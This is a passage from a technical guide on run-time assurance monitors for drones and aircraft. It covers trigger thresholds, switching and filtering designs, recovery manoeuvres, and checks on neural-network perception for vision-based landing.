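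D = ε + vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b.

The drone now covers 10.4 m during the delay and reaches 21.5 m/s, from which it needs 57.8 m to stop. The threshold is about 73 m. A monitor set at 65 m could let the drone cross the boundary at 8 m/s. Under ASTM's 2021 definitions, any such crossing counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system.

A further 0.1 s of delay would add almost 4 m to the threshold, because the drone would travel further before braking and would also brake from a higher speed.

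If the threshold is set too early, pilots find the automatic recoveries a nuisance, so the designers of Auto GCAS needed to know how late a recovery must start to avoid this. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery was acceptable if it began with less than 1.5 s to spare, where zero means that the aircraft just scrapes the ground. All allowances for delay, terrain data and navigation error must fit into this interval. In 2016 an F-16 whose pilot had lost consciousness fell at more than 900 feet per second before the system recovered it. At that rate, 1.5 s corresponds to about 1,350 feet. In shallow flight near the ground it corresponds to much less height. For low flying, Auto GCAS gives pilots a second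 setting with smaller buffers and less protection.

### Wind, model error and sensor error

The equations so far describe an ideal drone in still air. To account for wind and the ways a real drone differs from the ideal one, the engineer adds a disturbance w and requires the invariance condition to hold for every value of w in a bounded set W. Weekly and Bayen's reachability calculation does the equivalent by assuming that the disturbance always takes its worst possible value.

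Suppose wind can push the drone towards the boundary with an acceleration of up to 0.5 m/s². This adds to the drone's acceleration during the delay and subtracts from its braking afterwards. Suppose also that the speed measurement may be 1 m/s too low. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the row above.

| Assumption added | Speed when braking starts (m/s) | Distance during delay (m) | Braking distance (m) | Threshold with 5 m position error (m) |
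|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed during the delay | 20 | 10 | 50 | 65 |
| Function may accelerate at 3 m/s² instead | 21.5 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 73 |
| Wind may push at 0.5 m/s² | 21.75 | 10.4 | 67.6 | 83 |
| True speed may be 1 m/s higher than measured | 22.75 | 10.9 | 73.9 | 90 |

A modest wind or a speed error of 1 m/s adds more to the margin between the trigger threshold and the boundary than the whole position error does. The applicant should therefore not assume that better position data will allow the threshold to be set much closer to the boundary.

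A monitor that relies on simulation has to predict every path the disturbance could cause. For some systems, Hobbs and colleagues give an efficient method that encloses all the possible states in a box by simulating a single system with twice as many variables. The box also contains states that the vehicle can never reach, so the monitor will sometimes act earlier than it needs to.

The mathematics does not show how to choose W. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee is no longer valid if the real aircraft departs from the model by more than the bound. The drone's 4 m/s² must hold with the heaviest load and the weakest permitted battery, which only tests can establish. Gusts have no firm maximum, so the applicant has to pick a limit, stop flights when forecast winds exceed it, and count the remaining chance of a stronger gust as a way for the protection to fail.

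### Fixed and moving envelopes

ASTM's 2021 edition allows the limits and the trigger threshold to be static or dynamic, but the designer must determine them during design. A threshold can therefore change in flight, provided it follows a rule the assessor has already seen.

With a fixed threshold of 73 m, the drone's monitor needs only a position and is easy to test, but it also depends on an assured limit that keeps the drone below 20 m/s. Even a drone inspecting a fence at 5 m/s must stay 73 m away. A threshold that follows the formula for D falls to 13 m at that speed, but the monitor then depends on a speed measurement, which the applicant must also assure.

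The envelope moves if its edge is another aircraft or a storm, and the recoverable set changes whenever the wind does. Weekly and Bayen argue that when conditions are not known in advance, the guarantee from a set computed once before the mission goes out of date. Their solver recomputes the set inside the control loop, at least 74 times a second for a two-variable model of a craft drifting in wind. This is still thin evidence for certification. They checked the solver against an established one on eight cases and found close agreement in 64-bit arithmetic, but the fastest times come from 32-bit arithmetic. If a monitor used the solver, both the solver and the graphics processor it runs on would need to meet the monitor's assurance level.

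Faster computing also can't protect the drone from a sudden worsening of conditions. Suppose the air is calm and the drone is 75 m from the boundary at 20 m/s, just outside its 73 m threshold. Wind then rises to the level in the table, where the threshold is 83 m. The monitor recomputes and triggers immediately, but the drone is already 8 m too close and may not be able to stop in time. A moving envelope has to allow for how much conditions can worsen before a recovery ends, or the drone will at times be outside R even without an error in the untrusted function. The same applies when a fault shrinks the recoverable set.

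### Hazards without a measurable boundary

A trigger threshold works only if safe and unsafe situations differ in the measured state, and for some hazards they don't. For example, when two drones converge, one may misread the other's intention or wrongly decide that it has the right of way, while its speed, height and position are all normal. In another encounter with the same positions and speeds, the same manoeuvre would be correct. No function h of the measured state can separate the two cases, because it takes the same value in both.

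A designer can reply that another vehicle's intentions matter only if they lead to a collision, which can be measured. The monitor can assume the worst about that vehicle. Weekly and Bayen's three-variable benchmark is a problem of this kind, in which one vehicle pursues and the other tries to escape. The solver finds the states from which the pursuer can force a collision whatever the other vehicle does. Outside those states, a misread intention cannot cause a collision as long as the monitor acts in time.

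This protection takes a lot of space. The drone in the example needs 5.9 s to stop, including the delay, and in that time a second drone approaching at 20 m/s covers almost 120 m, so the threshold grows from 73 m to about 190 m. Stopping also does not help if the other drone keeps coming, so the recovery function must be able to evade it. The drone might have no recoverable states near a faster, more agile vehicle that was being steered to hit it. In practice, designers will make a milder assumption, such as that other traffic keeps its course or follows the right-of-way rules, so the guarantee again depends on an assumption about intentions.

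Another approach is to monitor rules about the order of events. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". Software turns each rule into a small state machine that reads events as they occur and classifies the history so far as satisfying the rule, violating it, or inconclusive. A violating history is called a bad prefix, a sequence of events after which no later behaviour can satisfy the rule.

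Suppose a drone must not cross ahead of traffic from its right until that traffic has passed. A state machine tracks whether the drone must currently give way. The designer can then define the recoverable set over pairs (x, q), where x is the drone's physical state and q is the state of the rule. The same position and speed may be acceptable with one q and forbidden with another, so the set's boundary can also account for wrong right-of-way decisions.

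A state machine alone may detect the violation only when the drone is already moving too fast to give way. Abate and colleagues therefore have the monitor request the untrusted controller's planned commands and simulate them. The monitor accepts a plan only if it leads back to a region where a backup controller can obey the rule indefinitely. It also stores each accepted plan so that the drone can complete the last safe one if the next request fails.

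The method covers only rules whose violation can be detected from a finite history. It covers "never cross ahead" but not "eventually let the other vehicle pass", since a drone that has not yet given way might still do so later. Abate and colleagues exclude such requirements because enforcing them seems equivalent to designing the whole controller. A designer can replace "eventually" with a deadline if someone can justify the time limit.

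The events must also be observable. A sensor may detect traffic on the right, but if it misses the traffic, the monitor will apply the wrong rule. No sensor detects that another pilot has seen the drone and intends to turn. Someone must also have thought of the rule beforehand. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, analysed flight tests of a system that lands a helicopter autonomously. The system succeeded under controlled conditions but could not complete the task in unanticipated situations, where a pilot would have used judgement. The tests did not evaluate a safety monitor, and failing to land is not the same as causing an accident, but the results suggest that rules written in advance will have gaps.

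Costello also tried to measure one part of pilots' judgement, which is deciding whether they know enough about their surroundings to continue. He simulated 729 combinations of error in a radar and an infrared sensor and fitted equations that predict the resulting error in a target's position. A monitor could stop the system from continuing when the predicted error exceeds a set limit. This would catch data too poor for a sound decision, but a system with excellent data can still make a wrong one.

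If none of these methods can address a hazard, the applicant has to control it without the monitor, for example by excluding mixed traffic from the operational design domain or leaving the decision to a human. The safety case should list such hazards separately.

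## Choosing how the monitor intervenes

Once the trigger threshold is set, the designer has to decide how the monitor detects in flight that the threshold has been reached, and how it then intervenes. Hobbs and colleagues describe two options for each decision, which can be combined freely to give four designs. An explicit monitor compares the vehicle's state with a recoverable set that engineers computed before the flight. An implicit monitor simulates the recovery manoeuvre on board and accepts the state if the simulated manoeuvre succeeds. If the untrusted function's command is unacceptable, a switching design replaces it with the recovery function's command, while a filter alters it by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe.

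### Switching to a recovery function

An explicit switching monitor repeats three steps in every control cycle:

1. Predict the vehicle's state one cycle ahead if it carries out the untrusted function's command.
2. Check whether that state lies in the recoverable set R.
3. If it does, pass the command to the controls. If not, pass the recovery function's command instead.

The vehicle never leaves R, because the monitor rejects every command that leads out of it and the recovery function keeps the vehicle inside.

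An implicit monitor has no formula for R, so instead of the second step it runs the simulated recovery described in the previous section, starting from the predicted state. The simulated path must end in a backup set, a small set of states that engineers have already shown to be safe indefinitely. A larger backup set allows a shorter simulation.

This design can work with an unproven recovery function. Suppose a neural network proposes emergency landing paths. The monitor simulates each proposal and stores the latest one that passes. If the next proposal fails, the vehicle flies the stored path. Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the simulation rather than the network. But ASTM's layout calls for an assured recovery function, so an applicant would have to argue that the monitor and the stored path together serve as one.

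The monitor must simulate the recovery, because simulating the untrusted function alone can miss the danger. Suppose the drone from the previous section is 45 m from its boundary at 20 m/s, and the monitor predicts two seconds of flight at constant speed. The monitor would approve, because the drone would still be 5 m inside the boundary. But the drone needs 50 m to stop, so it can already no longer stop in time. A longer prediction would help this drone, but *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that for any fixed prediction time, some system can no longer recover by the time a prediction of that length shows the danger.

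### Filtering the command

A filter uses a function h that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero on its edge. Nagumo's condition restricts the command only on the edge itself, which is too late for a practical controller. The filter therefore applies a condition throughout the set:

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, for example α(h) = kh with a positive constant k. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the set, where α(h) is large, but not at all on the edge, where α(h) is zero. With α(h) = kh, the condition implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−kt), so h can approach zero but never become negative. If there is always a permissible command that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function.

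In every cycle the filter finds the command u that

minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0 and the vehicle's physical limits,

where u_des is the untrusted function's command. If the command enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

For the drone flying straight at its boundary, h = 2bd − v² and dh/dt = −2v(b + u). The barrier condition becomes

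u ≤ −b + k(2bd − v²)/2v.

With a single command, the filter simply sends the smaller of u_des and this limit. Suppose the drone is flying at 20 m/s, with guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and k = 0.5 per second. At 100 m from the boundary, the filter permits an acceleration of up to 1 m/s². At 90 m, the drone may hold its speed but not increase it. At 60 m it must brake at 3 m/s² or harder, and at 50 m it must brake fully.

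If the untrusted function commands its maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², the filter begins to reduce the command at 120 m, whereas an ideal switch without delay would not intervene until almost 50 m. With k raised to 2, the filter first intervenes at 67.5 m, but the limit then drops from full acceleration to full braking within 17.5 m. These figures ignore delay and measurement error. To account for both, the designer has to calculate h from the worst distance and speed the drone could have when the command takes effect.

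Not every function h works. If h is the distance d, its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the command, so the filter cannot satisfy the condition by changing the command. Hobbs and colleagues point to extended barrier functions for such cases.

An implicit filter needs more computation because it simulates the recovery from the current state and applies a barrier condition to every point on the simulated path. It must therefore also calculate how a small change in the current state would shift each later point. For a rigid aircraft with twelve state variables, these sensitivities form a matrix of 144 numbers, so the computer has to integrate 156 equations instead of twelve. The recovery function must also be smooth, because the calculation uses its derivatives.

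Either filter can fail to find a permissible command that satisfies the condition, for example if an unexpected gust pushes the vehicle out of R. In theory an explicit filter needs no recovery function, but Hobbs and colleagues advise having one for this case. A filter also doesn't end the emergency. If a faulty function keeps steering towards the boundary, the filter will hold the drone near it until the battery runs down.

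### Comparing the four designs

| Design | What the applicant must prove | Computing in each cycle | Smoothness | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | The recovery function keeps the vehicle in the computed set | One prediction and one comparison | Abrupt | All control during a recovery, and any safe states that the computed set omits |
| Implicit switching | The backup set is safe and the simulation is accurate enough | One simulated recovery | Abrupt | All control during a recovery, and states whose recovery outlasts the simulation |
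| Explicit filter | Every state in the set has a permissible command that meets the barrier condition | One small optimisation | Gradual | Part of the command, starting earlier |
| Implicit filter | As for implicit switching, plus a smooth recovery function | A simulation with sensitivities, and an optimisation with many conditions | Gradual | Part of the command, starting earlier |

Hobbs and colleagues ran all four designs on a simulated vehicle that accelerates along a line towards an obstacle, with ten control updates per second. The two switching designs behaved almost identically, as did the two filters, and the filters kept slightly further from the edge of R. The simulation has only two state variables, so the test gives little evidence about computing load on an aircraft.

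For a vehicle with simple dynamics, explicit switching is probably the easiest design to certify, because the code does little more than compare numbers. If engineers cannot compute R, they have to simulate. A filter is most attractive when abrupt interventions are a problem, for instance with passengers aboard, but its optimisation software must meet the monitor's assurance level and have a guaranteed limit on its running time. The first edition of F3269 was based on switching, and according to Hobbs and colleagues, the revision allows for filters.

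### What the recovery function does

A temporary recovery returns control once the danger is over, while a terminal recovery keeps control until the flight or journey ends. The evidence an applicant needs depends on the manoeuvre.

| Recovery | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Stop or hover | The vehicle can stop in the worst permitted conditions, and can safely remain where it stops |
| Loiter | The whole circle, including wind drift, lies inside the envelope, and another recovery follows before the fuel runs out |
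| Land | A clear site is within reach, and the sensors and power needed for the descent will last |
| Terminate the flight | The vehicle comes down where an impact is acceptable, and the device works at the height and speed at which it may be needed |
| Hand over to a human | The person is alert, understands the situation and has time to act |

Stopping the vehicle is a safe intervention only in a suitable place. A car that stops in a fast lane exposes its passengers to the traffic behind, and Jackson and colleagues call emergency braking on an empty highway clearly unacceptable. A drone that stops and hovers uses up its battery and may be above a crowd, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air.

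Its usual substitute is a loiter circle, which takes up a lot of room. At 50 m/s and 30° of bank, the circle is almost 900 m across, and it drifts 600 m every minute if the aircraft does not correct for a 10 m/s wind. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an exact circle has no width, so the slightest disturbance takes the aircraft off it. The applicant therefore has to show that the controller returns the aircraft to the circle, or prove that a wider region around it is safe.

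Flight termination is simple to command, but the monitor must account for where the vehicle will land. A drone that descends under a parachute at 5 m/s from 100 m drifts 200 m in a 10 m/s wind, so a monitor that protects a boundary on the ground must trigger at least 200 m upwind of it.

If the monitor hands control to a human, the safety argument depends on that person. Jackson and colleagues consider such handovers a problem in cars because people's attention declines during long periods of supervision. The same objection applies to Skoog and Hook's proposal, which relies on a pilot.

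### Returning control

After a temporary recovery, the monitor has to decide when the untrusted function may resume. In an unlatched design, the function regains control as soon as the trigger condition no longer holds. This can cause chatter, which is rapid switching between the two sources of commands.

The drone example shows why. At 20 m/s in still air, the drone's trigger threshold is 73 m, which allows for half a second of delay. As the drone brakes, the threshold shrinks slightly faster than the remaining distance, so after one second the drone has 3.5 m to spare. If the untrusted function then regained control and accelerated fully, it would use up that margin in about a tenth of a second. The drone would lurch between accelerating and braking on its way to the boundary, wearing the actuators and alarming any passengers.

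One remedy is hysteresis, a separate and stricter limit for returning control, such as a 20 m margin instead of none. Another is to blend the two commands gradually as the vehicle approaches the threshold. A latched design keeps the recovery function in control until a release condition is met, such as a fixed time elapsing, a particular flight state or a human decision. Some also require a supervised computer reset before returning control.

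The release condition has to cover the untrusted function as well as the vehicle. A controller that accumulates past errors may build up a large correction during the recovery and apply it all at once when it regains control. If the original fault persists, the function will cause another intervention, so a designer may limit the number of returns in a flight and have the vehicle land once that limit is reached. A terminal recovery avoids these problems, but every nuisance intervention then ends the mission.

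### When several monitors demand different actions

An aircraft may have one monitor for terrain, another for traffic and a third for a geofence, which is a virtual boundary around its permitted area. Each can be correct on its own and still conflict with another. For example, climbing may avoid the ground and descending may avoid the aircraft above, while no manoeuvre avoids both. The aircraft is then in the recoverable set for each hazard separately, but not in the set for both together. An applicant who proves each monitor correct separately has therefore not proved that the aircraft can always recover.

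Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways of arbitrating. An integrated system considers all the hazards at once. Auto ICAS, for example, looks for manoeuvres that avoid the other aircraft without flying into the ground. An integrated system finds better manoeuvres than separate systems would, but it costs much more and takes much longer to develop. A modular system, such as the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, keeps each monitor and its recovery function separate and deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would. Engineers can verify and upgrade the parts more easily, but the module that chooses between them becomes harder to verify.

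A ranking also lets the aircraft break a lower-ranked limit, for instance by crossing its geofence to avoid the ground. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the geofence protects. In a filter, each hazard adds a barrier condition to the same optimisation, and the applicant must show that a single command can satisfy all of them at once.

Other monitors can block a recovery. An interlock monitor blocks manoeuvres that would be dangerous at that moment, for example while two vehicles are physically connected. A failure monitor stops the system from acting on a dead or outdated sensor signal. A false alarm from either removes the protection a recovery provides, so both need the same scrutiny as the monitors that trigger recoveries. The designers of the F-16's ground-avoidance system ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions.

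### Are monitors too cautious?

A common complaint is that monitors intervene too often. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for cars cannot have all three properties it needs: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when necessary, and preventing harm in a wide range of conditions. Their argument depends on the difficulty of recognising obstacles, so it is weaker for an aircraft monitor that needs only position and speed. But safety margins still make such a monitor intervene earlier. The drone needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, yet its threshold is 73 m in still air, and also allowing for wind and an error in measured speed would raise it to 90 m.

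To compare designs, Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long the recovery function is in control, how much the system changes commands, how close to the boundary of the safe set it acts, and how large that set is. If the computed set is too small, a better calculation will enlarge it. If the recovery function is weak, adding manoeuvres helps because the monitor can then wait until only one of them would still work.

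#### Learning when to switch

Researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a decision rule by trial and error to earn more reward. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a six-rotor drone whose recovery function switched off the rotors and opened a parachute. The simulator had more than 250 variables, but the learned rule used nine: distance to the geofence and speed, each in three directions, wind in two, and whether the parachute was open. The rule combined them linearly so that engineers could read and check it. The penalty was 1 for leaving the envelope and an adjustable amount α for opening the parachute.

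At first the program opened the parachute in every training flight, so it never learned the value of completing a mission. The researchers fixed this by first training it on flights recorded with a simple rule that opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the geofence. The learned rule then gave a consistently better balance between envelope exits and parachute openings than the fixed rule did, in random winds that carried an unprotected drone out of the envelope in about a quarter of flights. These results are plotted as curves, without tabulated figures. The fixed rule ignored speed and wind, so the comparison does not show that learning beats a threshold that accounts for both. The parachute model added only vertical drag, which left out the extra drift of a canopy in wind.

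Lazarus and colleagues' rule has no formal guarantee. It treats an exit as a penalty to weigh against others. If α were 0.1, the penalty for an exit would be only ten times that for opening the parachute, and the program could complete more missions by allowing some exits.

Miller and colleagues tried to make safety a strict requirement. Their program earned a reward for each step under the untrusted controller and a penalty for entering an unsafe state. They set the penalty at

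−r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where r_max is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of states, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. All the rewards together cannot exceed r_max/(1 − γ), and the penalty outweighs that sum even if the violation comes as late as possible. A rule that leads to a violation therefore always ends with a negative total. Miller and colleagues prove that if the best rule has a total of zero or more, it is safe and also makes the most use of the untrusted controller.

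The method was tested in five simulated scenarios, from cruise control on a straight road to a fleet of four aircraft following a leader. The maximum length of a run, usually 400 steps, replaced n. With γ = 0.995 and a reward of 1 per step, this gives a penalty of about 1,500. The learned rules caused no safety violations in the reported tests, even from starting positions absent from training. They usually allowed more use of the untrusted controller than rules based on simulation or reachable sets, often by more than 50%, but the reachable-set rule allowed more use in two scenarios. Except in cruise control, the comparison rules checked only whether predicted states were safe, not whether they were recoverable, and some of these rules violated safety.

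The theorem applies to the best possible rule on a model with finitely many states. Miller and colleagues trained networks with about 530,000 to 2.1 million parameters, but there is no proof that any of them is the best rule. The evidence for their safety therefore comes from simulation, and a monitor that used one would itself be unproven.

It is also hard to define excessive caution. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the untrusted controller takes the system to a state from which only that same controller can bring it back. A monitor that keeps to the recoverable set never allows this move. The optimal rule allows it, but is safe only if the untrusted controller behaves as modelled, an assumption that run-time assurance is meant to avoid. Retraining the controller could invalidate the rule.

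#### Letting the monitor and the learned function cooperate

A more recent proposal, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), keeps a fixed monitor but lets it exchange information with the learned function. It builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars in which a verifiable obstacle detector stops the car if the learned system misses an obstacle. This detector has no lane information, so it also brakes for harmless objects beside the road.

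Synergistic Simplex adds two links between the monitor and the learned system. Through the first, the monitor reports which limit the learned planner's plan breaks and requests another plan. It checks the new plan and brakes if that one fails too. This keeps the original guarantee, since the car never carries out an unchecked plan. Through the second link, the monitor receives the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries and uses it to choose a response. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and takes no action for others.

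Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in a driving simulator with parked obstacles that the learned system was made to miss, with ten runs for each design in each situation. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned system alone crashed every time, while both monitored designs, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, stopped in time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no design crashed, but Perception Simplex completed only one of its ten runs and Synergistic Simplex completed seven. Completed runs took about 15 seconds with either monitor and 10.5 seconds without one. The replanning link needed a different simulator because the first driving model could not accept outside limits. In that simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. Nobody has yet shown the two links working together in one system.

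A monitor that uses learned outputs normally breaks the separation between trusted and untrusted parts. Bansal and colleagues allow a learned output only if it neither feeds into the monitored function nor depends on that function. They prove that a fault in obstacle detection alone then cannot cause a collision. The proof assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors, a speed within the detector's limit and correct lane estimates.

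The result depends heavily on the last assumption. In the experiment, lane and obstacle estimates came from one model using the same camera and laser data, so a single cause could plausibly corrupt both. Suppose a lane fault has a 10% chance of making the car's plan unsafe and a 50% chance of misleading the monitor, and a missed obstacle has a 90% chance of making the plan unsafe. If both faults occur, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give a probability of failure of 10% for Perception Simplex, about 50% for Synergistic Simplex and 91% with no monitor. They reply that neither design guaranteed safety with two faults, and that a car with a faulty lane estimate is in danger anyway. The formal guarantee does exclude that case, but an assessor would still need evidence of how often the two estimates fail together.

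## Monitoring a function that perceives the world through a neural network

The trigger thresholds worked out so far are all calculated from a measured position and speed whose error stays within a stated bound. A network that finds the runway in a camera image has no such error bound. Suppose an aircraft lands by camera alone and must stay within 20 m of the runway's extended centreline. If the network places the runway 30 m too far to the left, the aircraft flies 30 m left of the true centreline while the monitor calculates a deviation of zero. The monitor misses the error, even though its code and limit are correct, because it gets the position from the function it is supposed to guard against.

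The applicant can give the monitor another source of position data, or add checks on whether the network's estimate is usable for the current image. Each of the five available kinds of check misses errors that another might catch.

### What each check can catch

The simplest check compares the aircraft's position, attitude and surroundings with the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the network is meant to work, without using the image. The rules are few and explicit, so engineers can verify them with ordinary methods. They catch an approach that is too steep or a landing in forbidden weather if another sensor measures the slope or the weather, but they don't catch mistakes the network makes in permitted conditions.

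A second check, called out-of-distribution detection, compares each image with the training images and rejects those that differ too much from them. It can detect fog, glare, electronic noise or an out-of-focus lens, which may not be detectable from the aircraft's position or attitude.

Plausibility checks test whether the network's output is physically possible. A runway has a known shape, so its four corners can appear in the image only in certain arrangements, and an aircraft moving at 70 m/s cannot shift by 50 m between images taken a tenth of a second apart. Such rules catch impossible shapes and sudden jumps, but not a steady error. If the network locks on to the parallel runway next to the intended one, the detected corners still form a valid shape and move smoothly, so the output passes the checks.

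Comparison with an independent sensor can catch that error. Systems that keep drones clear of other aircraft already use this method, as *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, explains. Many aircraft broadcast their own position by a radio system called ADS-B. These broadcasts are precise but can be faulty or forged, so a drone may manoeuvre automatically in response to one only after a second sensor has confirmed the position. The industry standard DO-365B requires the two sources to agree within 0.25 nautical miles in range and 200 feet in altitude, and the drone must repeat the comparison every ten seconds. The tolerance for bearing error widens from 0.8° beyond 14 nautical miles to 14° just beyond 1 nautical mile, because the same position error covers a larger angle at close range. The comparison catches large errors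 whatever their cause, but it misses errors smaller than the combined inaccuracy of the two sources.

The last kind of check uses the network's internal values. Engineers record the values that occur when the network's output is correct, and the monitor rejects an output if its internal values differ from those recorded. This could catch an error even when the image looks ordinary and the output is plausible.

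### A comparison on landing images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three of these checks on one task, drawing a box around the runway in an image taken during landing. They trained a small object-detection network, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An output counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that matched the true one too loosely. (The area common to both boxes had to be at least 70% of the area they covered together.)

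The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside a landing cone, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway and within set limits on path angle, roll, pitch and yaw. It took these values from data stored with each image, used in place of satellite navigation and inertial sensors. It could not check the weather, because the dataset does not record it. The unfamiliar-input monitor calculated each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of visual complexity) and quantity of edges, and rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training set. The internal monitor used training images on which the network had been right. It took the values these images produced in the network's last layer before the output and enclosed clusters of them in boxes. It then rejected any detection whose values fell outside every box.

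Dario and colleagues report three measures, each as a share of all images: wrong outputs that the monitor rejects, wrong outputs that it accepts, and correct outputs that it rejects. The table converts them to counts per 1,000 images and adds the error rate among accepted outputs.

| Monitor | Hits (wrong, rejected) | Misses (wrong, accepted) | False alarms (correct, rejected) | Correct, accepted | Error rate among accepted outputs |
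|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 798 | 20.2% |
| ODD limits | 46 | 156 | 159 | 639 | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 41 | 161 | 150 | 648 | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 40 | 162 | 66 | 732 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 487 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three checks complement one another, since together they catch about half of the errors and each alone catches about a fifth. But together the checks also reject 408 of every 1,000 images. Rejecting that many at random would catch 82 of the 202 errors, only 15 fewer than the checks did. More than one in six of the outputs that pass all three checks are still wrong.

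The false alarms matter more in flight than in a table of single-image results. At 70 m/s an aircraft takes about 77 seconds to fly through the landing cone, and a camera taking ten images a second records about 770 in that time. If a single rejection were enough to abandon the landing, hardly any landing would succeed. A designer could make the monitor wait for several rejections in a row, but it would then also take longer to act on a real error, and the timing budget would have to include that delay.

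Some of these figures are worse than they would be in service. About a fifth of the test images lay outside the landing cone, where the ODD monitor is supposed to reject even a correct output, and a normal approach would produce far fewer such images. The network is small, the unfamiliar-input monitor is deliberately simple, and better versions of both exist. Dario and colleagues still conclude that the checks reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

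### Why an unfamiliar image is not the same as a wrong output

The unfamiliar-input monitor caught 41 of 202 wrong outputs (20%) and rejected 150 of 798 correct ones (19%), so on ordinary images its verdict was almost no help in telling whether the network was right. The network handled many unusual images correctly and made most of its mistakes on images that looked normal.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the same test images in five ways, each at three strengths, and left the position data unchanged. The next table gives the unfamiliar-input monitor's results per 1,000 images for three of these conditions.

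| Images | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41 | 161 | 150 | 648 |
| Light electronic noise | 319 | 0 | 679 | 2 |
| Heavy fog | 281 | 12 | 666 | 41 |
| Medium frosted blur | 60 | 327 | 134 | 479 |

With light noise, the monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected 998 of 1,000 images. The network had handled more than two thirds of those correctly. The monitor behaved almost the same way in heavy fog. Rejecting nearly everything may be acceptable if the condition is rare and the aircraft can abandon the landing. Frosted blur is more worrying because it made the network wrong in 39% of images but barely changed the four statistics. The monitor rejected a smaller share of the wrong outputs (16%) than of the correct ones (22%).

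An applicant who reports that a monitor detects 99% of foggy images has shown only that it recognises fog. The safety case depends on the share of dangerous outputs that the monitor rejects, which engineers can measure only by comparing the network's outputs with ground truth.

The internal monitor comes closer to that aim. On ordinary images, it rejected 20% of the wrong outputs and only 8% of the correct ones. However, its evidence comes from the network, so a disturbance that disrupts the network can also make this evidence unreliable. Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on 816 of 1,000 images, and the monitor caught 47 of those errors.

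### Looking for the runway inside the network

European guidance treats a network's internal representation as something to monitor, alongside its inputs and outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tried to monitor that representation in a form that an assessor can inspect. Their network finds the four corners of a runway, from which other software can calculate the aircraft's position. The network divides the image into 256 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers.

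Those numbers have no obvious meaning individually, so Valentin and colleagues searched for 512 recurring patterns from which they could closely approximate any patch by adding up at most eight. The images came from two simulators and two satellite-imagery services. They labelled a pattern as content, such as a runway edge or threshold marking, if it occurred about equally often in all four sources, and as style, such as a colour palette, if it was concentrated in one or two. The network's output layer placed 82% of its weight on content patterns.

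The monitor then calculates

p = σ(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + …),

where each a is 1 if a pattern is present and 0 if it is absent, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The constant b cannot be positive and the weights β cannot be negative, so the monitor rejects an image by default and each pattern it finds can only count towards acceptance. Training reduced most of the weights to zero and left 34 patterns in use, 78% of them labelled as content. An engineer can look at example patches for all 34.

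To test the monitor, Valentin and colleagues cut two kinds of crop from the same images, one containing the runway and the other with all four runway corners outside the frame. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, which means if one crop of each kind is drawn at random, the one with the runway gets the higher score 96% of the time.

The benchmark shows that the monitor can tell whether a runway is present, but a landing system also needs it to tell whether the network has located the runway's corners accurately, which is much harder. The median corner error on test images was 1.9 pixels, and Valentin and colleagues warn that errors above two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight. Nearly half of the images may therefore have errors that large, and the benchmark does not measure how many of them the monitor would reject. AUROC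 also does not specify where to set the limit for rejecting an image, so it gives no false-alarm rate to compare with those of Dario and colleagues.

The labels are also uncertain. The dividing line is the median, so half of the patterns always count as content. If all four image sources happen to share a feature such as clear skies, a pattern that responds to clear skies will be labeled content. A high share of content is also weak evidence that a network is accurate, because a version of the network trained from scratch placed 80% of its weight on content, almost the same share, yet had a median error of 3.2 pixels.

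### The Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration

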